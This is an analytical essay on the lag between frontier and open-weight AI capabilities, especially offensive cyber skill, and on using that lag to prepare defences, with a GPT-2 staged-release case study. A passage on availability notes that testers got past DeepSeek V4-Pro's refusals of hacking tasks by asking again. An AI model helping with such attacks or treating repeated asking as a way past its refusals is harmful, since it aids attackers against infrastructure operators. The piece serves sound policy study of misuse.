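# The lag between frontier AI and widely available capability as time for society to prepare

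## What the lag is and why it might be used to prepare

A new ability in artificial intelligence (AI) usually appears first in a few expensive systems run by large companies, and reaches cheap or freely downloadable systems months or years later. The time in between is the lag. Several researchers have proposed using it to prepare. While only a few companies control a dangerous ability, governments and firms can already see what will become widely available and build defences before criminals or terrorists get it.

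Software security provides an example from 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its own account the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to carry out an attack, such as taking control of the computer.) Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected defenders so they could find flaws first. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, Z.ai at first withheld the model's files because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, then put them online on 28 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic, which competes with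 Z.ai, and concluded that it is also strong at building complete exploits without human help.

Mythos Preview was a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at the time. It was also a *closed model*, meaning that Anthropic kept its weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) and outsiders could use it only through Anthropic's service. GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. This difference affects *safeguards*, the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit misuse. A company that runs a closed model can tighten its filters or ban an abusive customer after release, but Z.ai can't do either for a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's machine.

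A *fixed capability* is a set level of ability, such as being able to write a working exploit, as opposed to whatever the best model can do today. The *lag* is the time between a fixed capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. For exploit-writing it looks like four or five months, from April to the end of August, but the figure depends on how the capability is defined. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit for it. By Z.ai's own figures, as reported by KIberblick, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, just ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but it trailed both at exploiting them. The figure also depends on what counts as widely available. The same article gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running the model and calls the hardware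 hurdle brutal, so being able to download the model for free is not the same as having a free attack tool.

### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper attributes such falls in cost to chips that deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms that need less computation for the same result.

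Their model is short enough to write down. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of operations, H(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, so that

p = A(H(i)).

Performance here means an objective measure, such as the error rate on a test. Both H and A improve over time, so the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year. The spending needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, and more actors can afford it; this is the *access effect*. The performance attainable on a given budget also rises, including for the richest developers; this is the *performance effect*. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which describes the same two effects for reductions in the amount of data a model needs.

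Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three actors: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. "Capability X" appears once performance passes a threshold, which nobody reaches at first. The leading company reaches it after one round of improvements, the second company after two, and the individual after three. By then the leader has moved well past X and may have discovered another capability that nobody else has. The same trend therefore spreads old abilities and produces new ones at the frontier, so a dangerous ability will most likely appear first at one of a few well-funded developers. Defenders could then have a *lasting advantage*, a lead they keep renewing because they always have better models than attackers, rather than a single head start.

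The simple version of the model assumes that spending stays constant, that every actor benefits equally from improvements, and that each actor can use only the models it has trained itself. Relaxing the first two assumptions tends to lengthen the lag, because leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret. Relaxing the third can end the lag immediately. When a developer publishes the weights of a strong model, everyone else avoids the cost of training it, and the release can't be undone. Anyone who steals the weights avoids that cost too. *Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives rivals another shortcut. Smaller actors also catch up in fields where better models eventually stop being more useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits.

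Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. They say the success of society's countermeasures depends on how long this period lasts.

### The case for nonproliferation, and Toner's answer

Another option is to prevent the spread altogether, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for in the case of terrorists and small rogue states. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.) The paper argues that technologies that favour defenders should spread widely, but that those that favour attackers and can cause a catastrophe should not.

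Hendrycks and colleagues count biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the threats where attackers have the advantage. They note that a pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and that power and water systems have a long *patch gap*, the time between the publication of a software fix and its installation on users' machines. Some of this software goes without fixes for years or decades because the plant cannot stop running, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment only works with the old version. They acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is in a much better position.

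Their programme has three parts. Governments would license and track high-end AI chips, using inspections and chips that report their own location. Developers would protect model weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but the three think it implausible that developers could stop a superpower's spies. Companies would build safeguards into their services and check the identity of customers who want access to hazardous knowledge. Because releasing weights is irreversible, they also propose an international agreement against releasing any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

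Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and a former OpenAI board member, replied the same year in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She shares most of their concerns. She agrees that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that present institutions cannot reliably prevent them. But she rejects their conclusion that strict and indefinite nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

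She starts by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever systems are currently the most advanced. These need enormous and growing quantities of chips, so a government can find and monitor them. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive for the first developer, but the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Terrorist misuse is in this second category because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

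Toner then asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology had developed in the same way, so that each year a bomb needed less uranium, and the uranium needed less enrichment. Inspectors could begin by monitoring a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more invasive as it covered more people and everyday materials, and less effective because each addition would create another chance to miss something. With AI, she writes, something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

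This seems right but incomplete, and it reveals a gap in the case for chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to enriched uranium, and cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. They infer that restricting chips would substantially limit rogue actors. But the correlation is just as consistent with the access effect, in which more computation always produces a better model, while matching last year's model takes less computation than it used to. The inference is therefore much safer for capabilities at the frontier than for a fixed level of capability. Toner's analogy does not answer their claim about defence. If water utilities really need decades to fix their software, a few months' warning of what attackers will be able to do may not help them much.

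Toner proposes making the most of what she calls an "adaptation buffer" instead of relying on permanent restriction. The buffer is the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. For cyberattacks, her suggestions include training infrastructure operators, getting the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. She adds that she is an expert in neither field and means the lists as sketches. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she stresses that much of this work doesn't involve AI.

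She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping new frontier models private for a while, a modest friction she considers worthwhile even if someone calls it nonproliferation. Researchers can also provide earlier warning by forecasting particular capabilities and running trials that measure how much a model helps people do dangerous things.

Toner does not promise that any of this will be enough. She is pessimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil. The window for any one threat may also be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. And someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare. In the interview she says that a disaffected teenager can pick up a new model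 far sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can work through their old code. She expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually favours defenders.

The argument doesn't rule out export controls on chips, which may still make sense for limiting who can train frontier models. Toner also sets aside the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, though they have long experience adapting to the misuse of powerful tools.

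The two camps may differ less in practice than the titles suggest. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two and some time for defenders, which is close to her own position. Some disagreement remains, though. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, warns that the effort to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from better cyber infrastructure. This concern about priorities is not a finding, but it bears on Toner's plan, which needs delay and preparation at the same time.

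### What counts as preparing

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of preparation "adaptation". They define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They contrast it with measures that change the capability or its spread, such as training a model to refuse requests or releasing it in stages. Climate policy similarly distinguishes building sea walls from cutting emissions.

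They sort adaptive measures by where each one interrupts the path from use to damage. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write tailored emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving him access to secret files. The company can *avoid* the attack by making its employees' names and addresses hard to find, and the state can help by making punishment likely. If he sends the emails anyway, the company can *defend* itself with staff training, warnings on suspicious messages and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. If he gets in, the company can *remedy* the situation, for instance if it has planted false documents among the real ones so that a foreign buyer cannot rely on what he sells. For attacks on infrastructure, remedies include backup power in hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

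Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and do not claim that any particular measure works. In their view, a society must be able to repeatedly identify and forecast the risks, find and assess responses, then carry the responses out and measure the results. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience". They expect trouble with the last step, as happened with smoking, where decades passed between a wide understanding of the harm and effective measures against it.

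### A test for whether the time is enough

Toner's buffer can be stated as a length of time, and then compared with the time that the defences take:

window = date of wide availability − date of warning

exposure = defence time − window (or zero, if the result is negative)

The *adaptation window* is the time between credible warning of a capability and its wide availability. *Defence time* is the time needed after the warning to put protective measures in place. *Exposure* is the period in which attackers have the capability but the defences are not yet ready.

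Suppose a developer publishes convincing evidence of a new capability on 1 January, and defenders need nine months to prepare, until 1 October. If an open-weight equivalent appears on 1 August, the window is seven months and the exposure lasts two months. If it appears on 1 May, the window is four months and the exposure lasts five. Shortening the window by less than half makes the exposure two and a half times as long.

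The window can be longer or shorter than the lag. It is longer when a good forecast gives warning before any model has the capability, and shorter when a developer overlooks what its model can do, or knows and doesn't disclose it. Pilz and colleagues measure their critical period from discovery in one passage and from disclosure in another. The difference matters to defenders, who cannot act on a result that a company hasn't disclosed. In the worst case, the warning comes after the capability is widely available, and the window is negative.

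The calculation also simplifies both when defences are in place and when attackers gain the capability. Organisations adopt defences at different times, the well-run ones first, and a capability that needs an expensive server reaches states and criminal groups before it reaches teenagers. A single figure for exposure is therefore an average over very different attackers and victims.

The subtraction also shows that Toner's two ways of widening the window are not equally reliable. Defence time and the window are both measured from the warning, so the date of the warning cancels out, and exposure is the time from wide availability to the completion of the defences. Delaying a release by a month therefore removes a month of exposure, provided the defenders keep working. A forecast that comes a month earlier does the same only if they also start a month earlier. If they still wait for the same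 alarming demonstration, the window and the defence time both grow by a month, and exposure does not change.

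## How the lag is measured and how long it is

To measure the lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that does about as well, and count the months between the two releases. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on a set of hacking exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. The lag on those exercises was therefore four months.

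The measured lag depends on the test used, how close two scores must be to count as a match, and the date from which the lag is counted. Recent estimates range from three to ten months, and even the same set of scores can give estimates that differ by a factor of two.

### Estimates across many abilities

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

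Epoch's estimate of October 2025 covered the period since January 2023. For each score that both closed and open models had reached, Epoch measured how much later the open models reached it. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as about three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, in line with the lag of about a year that Epoch had estimated in 2024. But Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, rated level with the best closed model on this index for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

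Epoch AI used a different procedure for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap was the number of days since that date. The gap therefore grows by one day each day between open releases and shrinks when a better open model appears. The average was four months.

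Epoch describes this gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. The increase may not mean much, since four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and one procedure averages over score levels while the other averages over days.

### Why the same gap can be four months or eight

Epoch also compared the scores directly and found that on an average day in early 2026, the best closed model was 8 points ahead of the best open one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch likened this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. There are several ways to convert these figures into a lag.

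| Calculation | Lag |
|---|---|
| Match dates, counting near-ties as a match | 4 months |
| Match dates, requiring a strictly higher open score | 6 months |
| Divide 8 points by 15 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the frontier's recent pace | 6.4 months |
| Count from GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | 8.5 months |

The four-month and six-month estimates differ because they treat ties differently. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. Epoch calculates the 8-point gap by subtracting one score from the other, without this allowance, so it makes sense that dividing the gap by the yearly pace gives a result close to the stricter six-month estimate.

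The 8.5-month figure comes from a comparison that Epoch offered only as an illustration. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, which is 8.2 points above the earlier model, so the frontier gained less than 12 points a year between the two, well below the 15 in the other calculation. Ending the comparison at GPT-5.5 also lengthens the interval, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 157.7 on 5 March, seven weeks before GPT-5.5 came out.

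The lag also depends on where the count starts. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of 8.4 months. Epoch instead counts from the last day when the best closed model scored no higher than Kimi. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Kimi's score on 18 November 2025. If no other closed model beat it earlier, the lag is only five months, even before any allowance for ties.

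For a fixed capability, the longer count is the right one, because GPT-5 had its capabilities from its first day and defenders could have started preparing then. Epoch's four months is a good estimate of something slightly different, how out of date the best open model is on an average day. A new capability probably stays exclusive to closed models for longer, and the same scores suggest something like six to eight months.

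### Estimates for cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the lag in this field. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

It first gave them 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million *tokens* per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model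 reads and writes.)

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on both. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks, but on the network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. Its lag on the network was more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range of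 four to seven.

Such a difference can arise even when one model is only slightly more reliable at each step. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of an attack 99% of the time and another 95%. Their chances of completing 32 steps in a row without a failure are 0.99³², or about 72%, and 0.95³², or about 19%. This calculation simplifies real attacks, in which steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

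AISI reports that the lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its account the gap has since narrowed. The earlier figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in full, and the later one comes from two models. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other organisations' data on general ability, also found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

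Epoch has since made a cybersecurity version of its index. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The six to seven months are counted back from October to the spring, when those closed models came out. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a little under six months after GPT-5.4 came out, so the interval between releases is somewhat shorter than the headline figure.

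Lyptus Research measured the lag using *time horizons*, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Across 291 offensive security tasks, the best models of early 2026 had horizons of about three hours, and open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. Separately, the horizon at the frontier doubled every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards, which implies that open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary, attributes the lag to one model, Z.ai's GLM-5. If so, the figure comes from a single comparison and is not an average.

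These cyber estimates agree reasonably well given how different the tests are, but they are not fully independent. If the summary is right about Lyptus, all three take a Z.ai model as the leading open system, so the lag in this field depends heavily on what one company can build and chooses to publish. Moonshot may be reducing that dependence. A joint British and American evaluation, which The Decoder also covered, put its Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, though still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

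There are fewer estimates for specific skills outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That is close to the cyber figures, but it doesn't justify assuming the same lag for other skills, such as helping with a laboratory procedure.

### What can distort the estimates

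All of these figures measure how long open models took to match past closed models, so they can't be used to tell when an open model will match today's frontier. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed all of "The Last Ones" in six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI cautions that a four-month lag behind February's models does not predict how long open models will take to match April's.

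Averages of past lags also tend to leave out the longest ones. Epoch's 2025 method could only use scores that open models had already reached, because the lag for any other score had not yet ended. Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch's cyber index, and no open model had matched it by mid-October 2026, six months after its announcement. That lag already equalled the usual estimate and was still growing.

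Meanwhile, the frontier has kept advancing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the general index, five points above the previous month's leaders. A report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's four-month figure, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 to older models, while CAISI compared it with current ones.

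The lag in months can also shrink without open models getting closer to the frontier in relative ability. If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every eight months, an open model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long. The same is true of an open model four months behind if the doubling takes four months. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, Help Net Security reported. Some of the narrowing that AISI found could therefore reflect faster progress at the frontier rather than open models catching up, though defenders would still have fewer months to prepare.

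The choice of benchmarks also introduces error. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers push harder to raise scores on public ones. An index that relies on public tests would then make open models look more advanced than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark belongs to the period in which it was designed. They say that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025 but that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think more highly of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. If they are right, the lag in useful work was longer than the lag in test scores in 2025, and may have shrunk faster since.

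Missing models can make the estimated lag too long or too short. Companies sometimes keep their best closed models to themselves, so the real frontier may be further ahead than public scores show, and leaving these models out shortens the measured lag. For example, Epoch's May 2026 data lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score.

Open models can be missing too, which makes the lag look too long. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, also had no ECI score in May. In October 2025 Epoch AI suspected that its estimate was too high because it could not yet score new open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it expected to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had scored 140.8, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 142.2, so its omission had probably not mattered.

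The way researchers run the tests can also put open models at a disadvantage. A model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and an attacker who depends on one open model has good reason to tune these. AISI made no special effort to do so and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a host that cuts off long answers or compresses the weights too heavily will lower the model's scores. AISI used outside hosts for the open models it tested, and Epoch's data include versions of several open models hosted by firms such as Fireworks and Together. Neither organisation estimates how many points hosting might take off the scores.

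Nobody has estimated the combined effect of these errors. Epoch names two for its own index, public benchmarks and unreleased models, which both make the lag look too short, while poor tuning and faulty hosting make it look too long. The size of each error probably varies from one model to the next, which is a good reason not to give much weight to a one-month difference between two studies.

### The lag for one particular harm

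A water company that wants to protect its pumps has little use for an average over hundreds of tests. It needs to know when a particular kind of attacker will be able to carry out a particular attack. The lag for that harm is

lag = date the attacker can do it − date a frontier model could first do it.

The lag starts when any model first succeeds at the critical task, whatever the cost. It ends only when an attacker can get a model that does the task reliably enough, within his budget and on hardware he can use. Most published comparisons test the frontier model and the widely available one under the same conditions, so they don't measure this lag directly.

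The critical task is the *bottleneck*, the hardest thing the attacker can't do without the model's help. Breaking into a company may require finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit, and then moving through the network to reach something valuable. Open models have not advanced equally at each stage, and GLM-5.3 is weakest at building exploits. It completed 130 such tasks in a timed test, against 247 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. An attacker who needs help with every stage has to wait until an open model can manage the hardest one.

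The lag therefore depends on the attacker. A criminal gang with its own exploit writers may only need a model to search for flaws faster, so its lag could be close to zero. A novice needs a model that can take him through the whole attack, so the results on "The Last Ones" are more relevant to him. They put GLM-5.2 almost seven months behind the frontier instead of four. Even that may underestimate the lag for attacks on well-guarded companies, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

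The required reliability depends on whether the attacker can try again after failing. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three out of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A gang that sends the same attack to thousands of companies can use a model with a much lower success rate. An attacker with one valuable target needs a model that usually succeeds the first time if the target's staff will close the hole after a failed attempt. Models can generally do a task occasionally before they can do it reliably, so the gang gets a usable model earlier.

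Spending more on tokens can partly make up for a weaker model. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study found that horizons double every 5.7 months, so the same increase at a constant token budget would take about ten months. An attacker who can afford five times as many tokens might therefore not have to wait for the next model. Lyptus found this effect for a closed model, however, and extra tokens may stop helping an open model sooner.

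Tokens from open models are also cheaper. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These amounts are approximate because AISI ran the open models through outside hosts, whose charges may differ from the developers' own prices.

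An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. This helps a lot if he needs many easy successes. It helps much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than its results on the narrow tasks would suggest. When the lag is measured at equal spending, it can thus be very short for simple attacks in bulk and much longer for a single complicated attack.

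Finally, measuring the lag requires a definition of "available". GLM-5.3 could be counted as available from its presentation or from the release of its weights two weeks later. For an attacker with an ordinary home computer, the date is later still, when a model with the same ability becomes small enough to run on it. An attacker who rents computing power doesn't have to wait for that, but leaves payment records and depends on a host that could cut off access. Built-in refusals add very little delay. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

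## GPT-2: a model held back, copied and made cheap

In February 2019 OpenAI made the first well-known attempt in AI to use such a lag deliberately. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more in prose that seemed close to human. It usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code, and publish only a much smaller version.

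OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It delayed the release to limit how many groups could do so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the delay an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

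### Nine months in stages

In May, as MIT Technology Review recounts, OpenAI turned the refusal into a "staged release" of larger and larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI paced its releases partly by what others could already build. It justified the May release partly by saying that many actors could already train a model of that quality. On 20 August, it released the third version with a follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019), and a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with outside researchers.

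Four research institutions used the interval to study the larger models. Cornell tested whether people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after someone *fine-tuned* the model, meaning trained it further on a particular kind of text.

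By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the original size. Nobody had published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, had decided against releasing a large one. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were also holding back the large versions of Grover, their own GPT-2-style model. These groups could now afford to train such models, so the lag lasted because several of them chose not to release one.

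Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy between OpenAI's August and November releases. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they followed its method and collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as the original. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

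The students argued that a delay could achieve little because copying was so easy. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding the model would hinder detection. The second argument has some force, but OpenAI had partly addressed it in May by publishing about 250,000 output samples from each size of model, including the full one. Anyone could train a detector on those samples without having the model.

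The adaptation window was therefore between six and nine months from the February announcement. It was closer to six if the relevant capability is writing text that people believe, because Cornell's volunteers rated the writing of the half-size version, available from 20 August, almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91).

### What the months bought

Research on detection during the interval was useful but mostly discouraging. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it also released a detector that caught about 95% of the model's output, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, if GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of a website's 100,000 posts and the detector misclassified 5% of both human and machine posts, it would catch 950 of the machine's posts but wrongly flag 4,950 written by people. Only about one flagged post in six would be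 machine-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the same website would wrongly flag 99 posts.

The partners also showed that some of the fears were realistic. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

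OpenAI's use of the Cornell scores in November is less convincing. The company said it was more inclined to release the full model because the gain in credibility over the half-size one was small. That is reasonable for a single step but would be weak as a general rule, because a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can release a very capable model through a series of small steps, none of which looks dangerous.

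The clearest product of the nine months was a set of release norms. Other laboratories copied the staged approach, and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, began a project on responsible publication. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. OpenAI kept to its schedule after others had released larger language models, to give the field one complete example to learn from.

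There is much less to report about defences outside the laboratories. OpenAI wanted detectors combined with *metadata* (information about an account or message other than its wording), human judgement and public education. Its timeline of the first six months lists papers, products, a dinner on publication norms and testimony in Congress, but no changes in how email providers or social networks worked. OpenAI had also asked governments to monitor the spread of AI capabilities, which could provide warnings but wouldn't block phishing emails.

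The harm was still mostly a forecast, so this doesn't prove that the window was too short. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done so, though it acknowledged that it could not see every threat. A platform would have found it hard to justify an expensive defence against attacks that nobody had observed, using detectors whose flags were mostly false positives.

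Five years after the release, Jack Clark, who had worked on it at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, said that forecasts of AI harms tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters are often wrong about when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He still supported the request that governments monitor AI, but had become warier of giving them new powers based on such forecasts, because governments seldom give powers back.

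This is a problem for the idea of an adaptation window, because a warning can be right about the kind of harm but too vague about when it will happen to get anyone to spend money on preparing. The GPT-2 case was a much better test of whether a developer could create a delay than of whether society would use one.

### The same model for $48

GPT-2 is also a good example of a fixed capability getting cheaper, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy has kept retraining models to its level. OpenAI did not state the original cost in its announcement. The usual figure of $43,000 is an estimate from Karpathy (2026), *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, based on a 2019 Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page. It assumes 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. The Brown students' $50,000 suggests the estimate is about right.

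| Date | Training run | Hours | Rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original (estimate) | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c | 24 | $28 | $672 |
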